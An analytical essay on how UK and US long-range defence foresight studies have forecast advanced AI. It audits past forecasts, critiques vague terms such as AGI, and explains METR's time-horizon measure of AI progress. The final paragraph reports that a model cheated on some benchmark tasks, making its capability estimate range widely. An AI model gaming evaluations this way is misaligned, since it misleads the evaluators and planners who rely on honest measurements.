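# Advanced artificial intelligence in long-range defence and government planning

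## What long-range trend analyses are and what they mean by advanced AI

A long-range trend analysis is a government study of how the world may change over roughly twenty to thirty years. Defence ministries, intelligence services and alliances such as NATO publish these studies, and the broadest cover population, climate, economics, politics and technology. The studies inform planning, but the staffs who write them usually say they cannot predict the future. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears in most of their chapters. How much it matters depends on the kind of AI the writers have in mind, because a world in which machines do most intellectual work would require different armed forces, and probably different governments, from a world with somewhat better software.

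The UK Ministry of Defence publishes two of the main long-range trend analyses. *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (September 2024), usually called *GST 7*, is the seventh edition of its series. *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), or FOEs 2040, starts from the same picture of the world and describes the conditions British forces may have to fight in. Allies publish narrower reports. NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025-2045* covers technologies that affect the alliance's forces, and Australia's *Strategic Science and Technology Outlook* is a similar report for Australian defence.

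### Why the horizon is about thirty years

*Global Strategic Trends* (GST 7) is intended for people who develop long-term plans, strategies, policies and capabilities in defence, in the rest of government and among allies, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's web page for it. Many of them are capability developers, the officials who turn a military need into equipment, people, training and doctrine. These officials commit money to things that will outlast the circumstances that justified them. The UK government's 1998 *Strategic Defence Review* said that major equipment takes years to develop and then typically lasts twenty-five years or more.

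In that 1998 review, the government announced that it would buy two large aircraft carriers. It signed the main building contract in 2008, and the Royal Navy commissioned the first ship, HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, in December 2017. The navy expects the ship to serve for about fifty years, until the late 2060s. Whoever settled its size in the early 2000s was therefore guessing what naval warfare would be like some sixty years later. GST 7's horizon of 2055 falls well within the ship's expected service life.

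Officials will make guesses of that kind with or without a study. The ministry argues that planners who lack one tend to assume a future that fits what they already believe. The European Union's security research institute, the EUISS (2021), gives a less flattering explanation for the use of foresight in US agencies, saying it caught on in the Pentagon in particular because it helped the department justify spending on weapons. Both motives can operate at once. A study that covers enough possible futures will contain one that supports almost any purchase, so it matters who wrote the study and how.

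Thirty years is the longest of several planning horizons in use. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page, a separate team writes concepts for how British forces might fight over the next fifteen years, and another works on problems up to five years out. AI does not fit neatly into these horizons. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people soon used, came out in November 2022 and spread between the sixth and seventh editions of Global Strategic Trends.

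### The British series

The 1998 review also led the ministry to set up the think tank at Shrivenham that writes the studies. According to *Learning from the UK defence force think tank*, by the New Zealand-based McGuinness Institute, the review concluded that all three services needed a clear, shared long-term view of how the armed forces should operate. The think tank was first called the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre and later the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC).

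In May 2001 the ministry commissioned a programme of strategic analysis from the new Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre. The first workshops met on 12 September 2001. The programme produced *Strategic Trends* (2003), which covered the period to 2030 and drew on more than a hundred contributors, including people from Goldman Sachs, Friends of the Earth and British American Tobacco, and a writer of military fiction. The centre published it partly to consult readers and enclosed a questionnaire.

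That first edition's definitions are still useful. A **trend** is a pattern of change, such as the rising average age of the UK population. A **driver** is a factor that causes or influences the change, such as better healthcare. A **shock** is an unlikely event with a large effect, such as a collapse of the global financial system. Later editions use "driver" more broadly, for a force that produces several trends at once. GST 7 has six drivers and 22 trends. One driver is technological advance and connectivity, and one trend is that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI.

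The method changed more than the vocabulary did. In 2003 the centre described where current trends would lead, defining "likely" as a confidence of 66 to 90 per cent and "probable" as more than 90. GST 7 starts from the premise that prediction is impossible. Alongside its trends it sets out five **scenarios**, which it calls pathways. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test whether a plan would work in that future. This is an improvement for a technology as unsettled as AI, because a single extrapolation hides the chance that trends will change. But it also makes the study harder to prove wrong, which makes it difficult to check the record of past editions.

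The edition numbers of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* are inconsistent, so the horizon year identifies an edition more reliably. The web page for *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* gives that number to the 2010 edition, which looked out to 2040, whereas GST 7 describes the 2010 edition as the third. The fifth followed in June 2014 and the sixth in October 2018. The UK government's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018) gave the interval between editions as four years, but the seventh came six years after the sixth.

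To make GST 7, DCDC's Futures Team first studied nine regions and five shared spaces, such as the Arctic, outer space and cyberspace. It then re-examined the regional findings by theme, tested them with specialists and looked for contradictions. The team included officers and civilians on loan from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. It commissioned or wrote more than 60 research papers, engaged 47 academic institutions, visited 40 countries in person or virtually, and by its own count dealt with more than 10,000 people. It also used an AI-based literature review and had approval to try out large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. The team always cross-checked the results. The methodology chapter has only one sentence on this trial, and it doesn't cover what the team used the models for or how well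 they did.

These large numbers are evidence of breadth, but there is no record of how many of the 10,000 people worked on AI. The contributing papers vary a good deal in weight. The bibliography includes work by the Met Office and RAND Europe alongside several papers by DCDC's postgraduate interns. The paper closest to AI covers advances in information technology out to 2055 and came from the ministry's own science laboratory in 2023. The text is also dated in small ways, such as calling Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google had dropped seven months before publication.

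Neither GST 7 nor FOEs 2040 represents official policy, as both state on their opening pages. This lets the writers describe futures that ministers would not want to endorse, and leaves ministers free to ignore them. DCDC still lists the National Security Strategy, the National Risk Assessment and the Integrated Review among the documents that its editions have informed, and early findings from GST 7 fed into the 2023 update of the Integrated Review. This is DCDC's own account of its importance, and "informed" could mean that its work changed a decision or was only cited.

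By the time of FOEs 2040, the foresight team had moved to the Military Strategic Headquarters, the same organisation as the staff who design the future force. FOEs 2040 reflects this move. It works out what each of GST 7's five pathways would mean for defence and keeps the features that recur. It is written mainly for force designers, looks fourteen years ahead instead of thirty-one, and runs to fewer than fifty pages. Planners can act on it more easily than on GST 7, but it may be less independent, since the people who describe the future now work beside the people whose plans the description is supposed to test.

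### The US series and its closure

The American counterpart, the *Global Trends* series, came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. The first edition, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), grew out of conferences held with a defence research institute in the autumn of 1996. New editions came about every four years, timed for the start of a presidential term. The seventh, *Global Trends* (March 2021), looked two decades ahead.

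The council gradually opened the work to outsiders. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, the first edition relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence agencies, and each later one drew on a larger and more varied group. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council in President Obama's second term, explained in a retrospective that secret information is hardly any help beyond a year or so, so the council had to reach out instead (Treverton (2021), in *Global Trends*). Intelligence agencies cannot collect plans for 2040 that nobody has written yet. The same limit applies to AI, where the most useful evidence on long-run progress lies largely with researchers and companies.

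It is doubtful that presidents used the series. The study *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* treats it as a rare example of real foresight in American foreign policy but concludes that it had little direct effect on policy.

The series stopped in August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote it, and cancelled the edition already in draft. In a fact sheet, her office, ODNI, said that Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis. ODNI also said that the group had pushed a partisan agenda and that the draft ran counter to "all of the current President's national security priorities". The closure was part of a wider reorganisation meant to shrink the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. As part of the reorganisation, Gabbard also told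 the intelligence agencies' research arm to prioritise funding solutions to near-term problems over long-term concepts.

Former officials disputed the charge. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff offensive, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Other former officials told the *Times* that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a retired CIA officer, argued that few intelligence products are further removed from current policy disputes, because the reports look fifteen to twenty years ahead and identify problems without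 proposing solutions.

The draft remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the complaint about its method is justified. Pillar's defence is based on earlier editions and does not show that this one was sound. But the fact sheet cites no passage from the draft, and its political complaint, that the draft conflicted with the president's priorities, would not identify a fault in the analysis even if it were true. A twenty-year study that never conflicted with a sitting president's priorities would be of little use to the next president, who was always more likely to benefit from it.

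The dispute was mostly about climate change, but the closure affects other subjects too. In *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, Sikorsky (2026) repeats a warning she and two colleagues made at the time of the closure that the government was destroying its capacity to analyse future trends. They named AI as one of the subjects affected. Rebuilding that capacity would take time, because staff need months to prepare an edition and have to start under one administration to deliver it to the next.

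The intelligence agencies' remaining public assessment is a yearly report to Congress, required by law. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI, but it covers threats "primarily during the next year". According to Treverton, secret intelligence works best at that range, but such a short outlook is of little use to someone choosing a ship. American defence planners still take some part in longer-range analysis, and the Pentagon's directorate for joint force development is listed among the contributors to FOEs 2040.

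### One word for many kinds of system

The studies that survive all use vocabulary that is too broad for planners. "AI" can refer to almost any software that does work which would otherwise need human perception or judgement. Most AI today rests on machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

- **Advanced AI** is AI at or beyond the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, including systems that do not yet exist.
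- An **AI agent** is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, without instruction at each step.
- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ, for instance on whether physical work counts and whether the comparison is with a typical person or an expert.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

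GST 7's glossary explains some thirty international organisations but no AI terms, and the FOEs 2040 glossary only spells out the abbreviation "AI". Across the two documents, "AI" refers to systems that have little in common.

| What the text calls AI | Document | What kind of system that is |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scored the chest X-rays of COVID patients | *GST 7* | A narrow tool trained for one task |
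| Processing inside smart clothing or contact lenses | *GST 7* | Small models that run without a network |
| ChatGPT and Bard | *GST 7* | General-purpose language models |
| "Self-developing" AI with reasoning skills | *GST 7* | Unclear; possibly a system that improves itself |
| Fusion of data from many sensors | *FOEs 2040* | Narrow tools, perhaps many together |
| Support for units that have lost contact with headquarters | *FOEs 2040* | Unclear; a decision aid or an agent |
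| The step from AGI to ASI | *FOEs 2040* | A system beyond human ability |

This loose usage affects the judgements as well as the wording. GST 7 forecasts that AI will surpass humans on "image-based tasks" by 2030, but its footnote cites a news item about GPT-3, a language model, matching undergraduates at reasoning. Progress in reasoning is weak evidence of progress on image tasks. The chapter on cyberspace lists machine learning and AI as if they were separate technologies.

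It is harder to tell what GST 7 means by AI that can "self-code or self-develop". It calls this "not an implausible development" in the longer term, and the first consequence it gives is a revolution in computer games. The phrase could mean software that writes software, which language models were already doing when GST 7 came out. It could also mean AI that designs its own more capable successors, but then games are an odd first example, since such a system could speed up every other technology in the volume. A planner would prepare for these two possibilities in quite different ways.

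FOEs 2040 makes a stronger but equally imprecise claim, that a "further evolution" from AGI to superintelligence is feasible by 2040. The word "further" implies that AGI will already exist, yet the document gives no date for AGI and no test for recognising it. Its closing list classes the replacement of AGI by superintelligence as a high-impact, low-probability outcome. The two statements are compatible, since an event can be feasible but unlikely, but readers who accept both could still expect different futures.

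The next sentence in FOEs 2040 uses neither term. It says that if "AI" verifiably outperforms humans, people will move from approving each machine action to supervising, then to merely starting the process, and in some circumstances out of it altogether. It does not specify the task at which AI must outperform them. A program that classifies radar tracks better than any operator would meet the condition for that one job, but would be nowhere near AGI. Commanders could therefore have to decide whether to step back from a machine's actions long before superintelligence exists, and without any agreement that AGI has arrived.

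## Checking what earlier editions said about AI

Loose terms make a forecast hard to use and, later, hard to check. Checking past editions is still worthwhile before writing a new forecast, because an analyst who finds that they predicted AI developments too late or too early can allow for it. DCDC has published five editions of Global Strategic Trends since the start of 2007, and a few of the dates in their forecasts have now passed.

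The centre does not seem to have published its own check of the earlier editions. Its staff reviewed them in 2016, when work on the sixth edition began, but the UK Ministry of Defence describes this as a search for gaps, inconsistencies, enduring trends and new topics, and does not mention accuracy. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which Muehlhauser (2019) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who ran DCDC in 2007, gave one reason for this neglect in his foreword to that year's edition: "there is seldom any reward for those who get the future right".

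Outsiders cannot check every edition because the second, from 2005, circulated only inside government, according to a timeline by the UK Ministry of Defence (2016). This probably explains the inconsistent edition numbers.

### How to score an old forecast

The audit itself is simple, and most of the work lies in the third step.

1. Copy out every statement about AI in its original words, including the dull ones.
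2. Note the date by which the writers expected the event and the word they used for its probability.
3. Decide what would count as right before looking up what happened.
4. Score the statement, and keep "cannot be scored" as a possible result.

The 2007 edition is best suited to this check because DCDC, formerly the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, gave its probability terms numerical meanings. "Will" meant a probability above 95 per cent, "likely" or "probably" above 60, "may" or "possibly" above 10, and "unlikely" below 10. The edition's boldest claim about AI was that "the replication of genuine intelligence is possible before 2035". The date is clear, but "possible" covers anything from 10 to 60 per cent, so the auditor has to pick a figure, such as the midpoint, 35. DCDC did not define genuine intelligence, so the auditor also has to supply a test, such as whether AI matches skilled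 people at nearly all intellectual work.

The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts of this kind, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Read as a 35 per cent probability, the centre's sentence scores (0.35 − 1)², or about 0.42, if genuine intelligence arrives before 2035, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. If it doesn't arrive by then, the score is about 0.12. On this reading the centre thought the event unlikely, even though the sentence looks prescient in 2026. Auditors average many scores because one means little by itself.

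This calculation is not possible for later editions. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Defence stopped assigning probabilities, saying they could be "misleading and simplistic", and it gave much the same reason in 2018. But it went on using "likely" and "almost certain" throughout. GST 7's methodology chapter does not define "likely" numerically either. Dropping the numbers left the judgements just as simple and meant that readers had to guess how confident the ministry was. Muehlhauser points to research showing that people attach hugely different probabilities to words like these.

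### The record from 2007 to 2024

In 2007 the centre treated AI mainly as a branch of cognitive science. It expected software to support decisions by simulating human thinking and machines to become able to kill without human intervention, and it rated both as likely by 2036. The 2010 edition seems to have had a different emphasis. The UK Ministry of Defence's web summary of it lists climate change, inequality, population growth, scarce resources and the shifting balance of power as the forces that would transform the world by 2040, and does not include technology.

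The 2014 edition's thirteen themes included automation and work but not AI itself. Its chapter on information covered processing power, large data sets and connected devices. By 2018, "Harnessing artificial intelligence" came first in a list of sixteen issues that the ministry rated for impact and uncertainty. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security*, which appears to quote the 2018 edition, includes a forecast that the move to a much more automated world would be faster than earlier transitions.

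The American series turned to AI at about the same time. In its 2012 edition, *Alternative Worlds*, the National Intelligence Council picked out four groups of technologies, for information, manufacturing, resources and health, and AI was not among them. The 2017 edition, *Paradox of Progress*, warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adapt. The technology chapter of the 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, listed AI separately among the technologies it examined, but cautioned that "timelines remain uncertain".

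The table scores eleven statements from the passages that deal most directly with AI and the computing behind it. They are a sample, so a percentage would mean little.

| Edition | Forecast | Date given | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "self repairing networks likely in the next 10 years" | 2017 | Data-centre software had long restarted failed programs and rerouted traffic by itself | Right |
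| 2007 | AI "likely to be employed to manage knowledge and support decision-making" | 2036 | Governments and companies used language models for both | Right, with ten years to spare |
| 2007 | AI and robotics "likely to enable the application of lethal force without human intervention" | 2036 | Several countries made weapons that could find and attack targets alone | Arguably true when written |
| 2007 | "replication of genuine intelligence is possible before 2035" | 2035 | General-purpose systems did much skilled intellectual work, including original mathematics | Open, for want of a definition |
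| 2014 | "some computers could have the processing power of the human brain" | 2023 | The fastest supercomputer passed a billion billion operations a second in 2022 | Right on most estimates of the brain |
| 2017 (US) | Automation and AI could change industries faster than economies adapt | None | AI had spread widely, but nobody had set a measure of adaptation | Cannot be scored |
| 2018 | Greater automation "likely to happen faster than previous transitions" | None | Chatbots had spread very fast, but their spread is not a measure of automation | Cannot be scored |
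| GST 7 | AI likely to surpass people "on image-based tasks by 2030" | 2030 | AI had beaten people at some image tasks for a decade | Already true or still open, depending on the task |
| GST 7 | AI that can "self-code or self-develop" is "not an implausible development" | "Longer term" | AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories | Too late |
| GST 7 | Language software may be "helping to break down language barriers" | 2055 | Phones translated speech as people talked | Already true when written |
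| GST 7 | Gains from smaller circuits and parallel processing "will soon reach the limits of physics" | "Soon" | New AI chips, which rely on parallel processing, still outperformed older ones | Wrong so far |

Only one of the eleven is plainly wrong, but several of the others passed too easily, including the 2007 forecast about lethal force. In the 1990s an Israeli company was already selling the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it without asking an operator. The centre may have meant something more sophisticated, since it wrote of replicating human judgement. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which is closer to that description. The auditor's choice between these readings moves the date the forecast came true by about twenty-five years.

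The 2014 forecast about processing power came out right even though its arithmetic does not work. The ministry stated that the best processors were close to matching a mouse's brain, that power was doubling every three years, and that some computers could therefore match a human brain by 2023 and be 100,000 times more powerful by 2045. Doubling every three years gives only an eightfold increase in nine years, but a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. The following twenty-two years would give a further increase of about 160 times, and a 100,000-fold increase would need a doubling every sixteen months. The footnote leads to a 2011 graphic in *Time* magazine entitled "The Year Man Becomes Immortal". An audit of the outcome alone would have counted this forecast as a success, even though its stated growth rate would have badly misled planners who relied on it.

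The forecasts were also wrong about how AI would be developed. In 2007 the centre grouped replicating intelligence with mapping human brain functions, as if one would lead to the other. Developers instead trained large networks on text, images and code, with fairly little understanding of how the brain works. Neuroscience would therefore have been the wrong field for planners to watch for early signs of capable AI.

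### Images, self-developing AI and the absence of AGI

GST 7 forecasts that AI will surpass people at "image-based tasks" by 2030. The forecast has a date, but it is hard to score because the phrase is ambiguous. If it covers only sorting photographs, a Microsoft system made fewer errors than a trained person at sorting them into a thousand categories in 2015, nine years before the ministry made the forecast. If it means every task that involves an image, from reading scans to judging whether a photograph shows a decoy, no agreed test exists. The news item in the footnote doesn't settle which reading the ministry intended. It describes an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers gave picture puzzles to the language model GPT-3, converting the pictures to text first because the model could not take in images.

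GST 7 was less accurate in placing AI that can "self-code or self-develop" in the "longer term", whichever of the phrase's two meanings the ministry intended. Tools that write software had already been on sale for two years when it came out. AI that helps to build better AI followed within about two years of publication. By then, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, though no laboratory had handed all of this work to AI. Readers of a study that looks ahead thirty-one years would have taken "longer term" to mean much more than two years.

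The UK Ministry of Defence's own source should have prompted more urgency. Two pages earlier, where the ministry first mentions self-developing AI, it cites a May 2021 magazine article titled "AI is learning how to create itself". The article was more than three years old when the ministry published, and it described the work as already under way.

GST 7's section on AI covers small models on devices, bias, generated media, fake video, computer games and brain interfaces, but not AGI. By 2024 several of the largest AI companies had said publicly that AGI was their goal. The ministry did not have to believe them, but a study meant to reduce surprise could have examined what would follow if they succeeded. FOEs 2040 covered AGI just eighteen months later, which suggests that the staff saw the gap.

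### What research on long-range forecasts has found

A sample of eleven is too small to show whether forecasts at this range are generally accurate. The study closest in subject is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s of what military technology would exist by about 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. They extracted 81 statements on land warfare, including a prediction that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy ground targets. They left out statements too vague to judge and removed caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available".

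Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, then scored the statements from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true. At least four of them assessed each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had a tested system, was selling one or was using one, even experimentally. Where assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

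The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for physical technologies such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries, or about once in 29 if half-right forecasts count as wrong. An older study by Richard Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, against less than half in other fields. Albright thought this was because computers were already following steady trends of rising capability and falling cost.

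These results are encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but 0.76 probably overstates how accurate the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti counted only technologies that somebody had forecast, and they call the failure to count missed ones a profound limitation. The pool also includes contradictory forecasts, such as one that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that an aircraft would carry one, so one of the two was bound to score well. However, the assessors marked forecasts for 2020 two years early, which would tend to lower the score. Kott and Perconti concluded that such forecasts were accurate enough to guide research spending, but both helped to run a laboratory whose long-term research depends on forecasts of this kind.

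Other studies give very different numbers. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent at shorter range. Most of the gap between 14 per cent and 0.76 may come from how success is defined. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within a margin either side of the forecast year, equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For GST 7's forecast about images, that would mean roughly 2028 to 2032. If an AI system first surpassed people in 2026, the forecast would fail that test because the event came too early, but it would pass Kott and Perconti's.

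Two smaller results show how much the assessment of a forecasting record depends on the comparison. A study of mental health care checked eighteen predictions from 1981 after thirty years and found thirteen correct, or 72 per cent. Each was a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would have got about nine right. William Halal's TechCast project reported average errors of between one and three years at a ten-year horizon, but it scored its own forecasts.

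Muehlhauser reviewed most of this work, including Kott and Perconti's, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the data needed to check some of the precise ones no longer existed. Hardly any forecasts stated a probability. The studies usually had no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as an extended trend line or a poll of educated people. He then paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, which had several of the same faults.

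He is right that a ministry cannot use the figures to predict how accurate its next forecast of AI will be. But they still support the narrower conclusion that people have forecast information technology more accurately than physical technology. This was true in two separate sets of forecasts made about thirty years apart, and the quality of the assessors would not easily explain it.

### How an audit can mislead

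Some forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could only play chess. Much of the AI material in Global Strategic Trends is similarly vague. For example, the phrase City Security Magazine quotes on AI and jobs, "may be disruptive, at least in the short term", would fit almost any future. Marking such statements as correct rewards vagueness, so they need a separate category.

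Hindsight is harder to guard against. Someone who has used a chatbot will read "genuine intelligence" in a 2007 document and think of chatbots, which its writers had never seen. It helps to fix the test before looking at the outcome and to use several assessors who work separately. When Kott and Perconti's assessors scored whether the forecast of robotic scout vehicles had come true, most gave full marks and one gave 0.3. Experts can disagree that much about whether something already exists, so a single auditor's verdict deserves little confidence.

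The choice of examples can determine the result. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that came true, while writers who think it hopeless list failures. A critic could make GST 7 look foolish with three sentences about images, self-coding and chip physics, and DCDC could make itself look far-sighted by quoting its 2007 lines on decision support and lethal force. The first step is therefore to copy out everything the earlier editions said about AI.

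Even a complete list covers only what the writers thought of. Neither the technology chapter of 2007 nor the information chapter of 2014 describes software that learns general skills from huge amounts of text, which was the development that mattered most. Kott and Perconti consider missing a technology as serious as forecasting one that never arrives. To find such gaps, an auditor can use an independent source to list the main developments in AI since an edition came out, then search the old text for each one.

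### Whether the errors lean late

None of the eleven forecasts predicted a development by a date that passed without it. Whenever the ministry got the timing wrong, it placed in the future something that had already happened or was about to happen. At first sight, this is good evidence that official forecasts predict AI developments later than they occur.

The finding that more forecasts were too late than too early is weaker than it looks, because only two of the deadlines, 2017 and 2023, have passed. A forecast for 2055 can be proved too late at any time but can't be proved too early until 2055, so a check in 2026 was bound to find more that were too late. "By 2036" is also only an outer limit, and an event that arrives in 2023 doesn't contradict it. Kott and Perconti's study doesn't help here, because they gave a technology that appeared in 1998 the same mark as one that appeared just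 in time.

Some forecasts were too early. Writers who predicted in 1964 that high-IQ machines would arrive by 2000 were too optimistic on most readings. In 2007 the centre thought tiny machines such as "nanobots" likely after 2020, but in 2026 they were still mostly confined to laboratories. The tendency to predict advances too late therefore seems limited to recent forecasts about software, and mostly to those in GST 7. The 2007 edition, which came out long before modern language models, has held up better than the 2024 one.

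The most likely reason is that GST 7 started from an outdated picture of the present. It cited articles from 2021 and 2023 in a field that changed every few months, and projected forward from there. Caution may have added to the delay. Parry admitted in 2007 that his team might have overestimated change in the short term and underestimated it in the long term, and explained that it was "difficult, indeed reckless" to imagine a fundamentally different world. The ministry acknowledged in 2018 that a trend-based method can give too linear a view.

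The sample is too small to justify taking five or ten years off every AI forecast, and doing the same for robots, drones or anything else that needs factories could make those forecasts less accurate. It would be more defensible to have someone who works with current systems check, just before publication, whether each software forecast has already come true. Writers can also give an early date alongside the central one, so that planners see what they would face if AI capabilities kept arriving earlier than forecast. The last two editions were six years apart, so writers can also revisit the AI chapter every year.

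They could also make the next audit easier by wording forecasts precisely and giving numerical probabilities. The forecast about images might have read: "By the end of 2030, an AI system will make fewer errors than trained analysts when identifying military vehicles in satellite pictures it has not seen before (90 per cent)." This is narrower and duller than the original, but a capability developer could use it and an auditor could score it in 2031. FOEs 2040 rates the arrival of superintelligence as low-probability without giving a figure, so whoever audits it in 2040 will have to guess what "low" meant.

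## Setting the starting point and projecting AI progress

GST 7's errors about AI came mostly from an outdated picture of the present, so the next edition needs a better starting point before it needs a better forecast. A usable baseline names a system, a date, a test and a success rate. For example: "In February 2026 the best public model completed software tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours about half the time." The analyst should also record whether the system is on sale, because AI companies use stronger models internally than the ones they release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had three internal models better than any public one, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

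Baselines for AI capability go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. The leading model's figure was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. By late February, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

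### Time horizons

Cotra measured AI progress by **time horizon**, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised the measure and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark. In early 2026 METR had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, lasting from one second to more than twenty hours.
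2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has finished a task, researchers estimate how long it would take.
3. Have the AI agent attempt each task several times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent.
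6. Repeat this for each leading model, plot the results against release dates, and work out how long the time horizon takes to double.

The curve in step 4 is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was a little over one hour, compared with twelve hours at 50 per cent. A planner who needs work done correctly four times out of five should use the 80 per cent horizon.

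A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of every kind of two-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

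The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown very fast. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 managed four minutes in March 2023, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The growth rate depends on the period measured. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months, but only 89 days since the start of 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, applies the same approach to cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The research firm Lyptus has applied it to cyber attack skills, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

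| Source | Tasks and success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, 50% | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR | Software, 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR | Software, 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, 80% | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber attack | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
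| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber attack | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Every series that covers two periods shows faster growth in the later one. But the latest measurements are the least reliable, because the tests have too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its early-2026 tasks. Of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5 to 66 hours.

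The choice of curve also affects time-horizon estimates. As a test, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under fifteen minutes. The model's record was then strictly better, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths may also have substantially inflated the leading models' time horizons, though METR could not say by how much.

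Cheating caused an even larger spread in estimates. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

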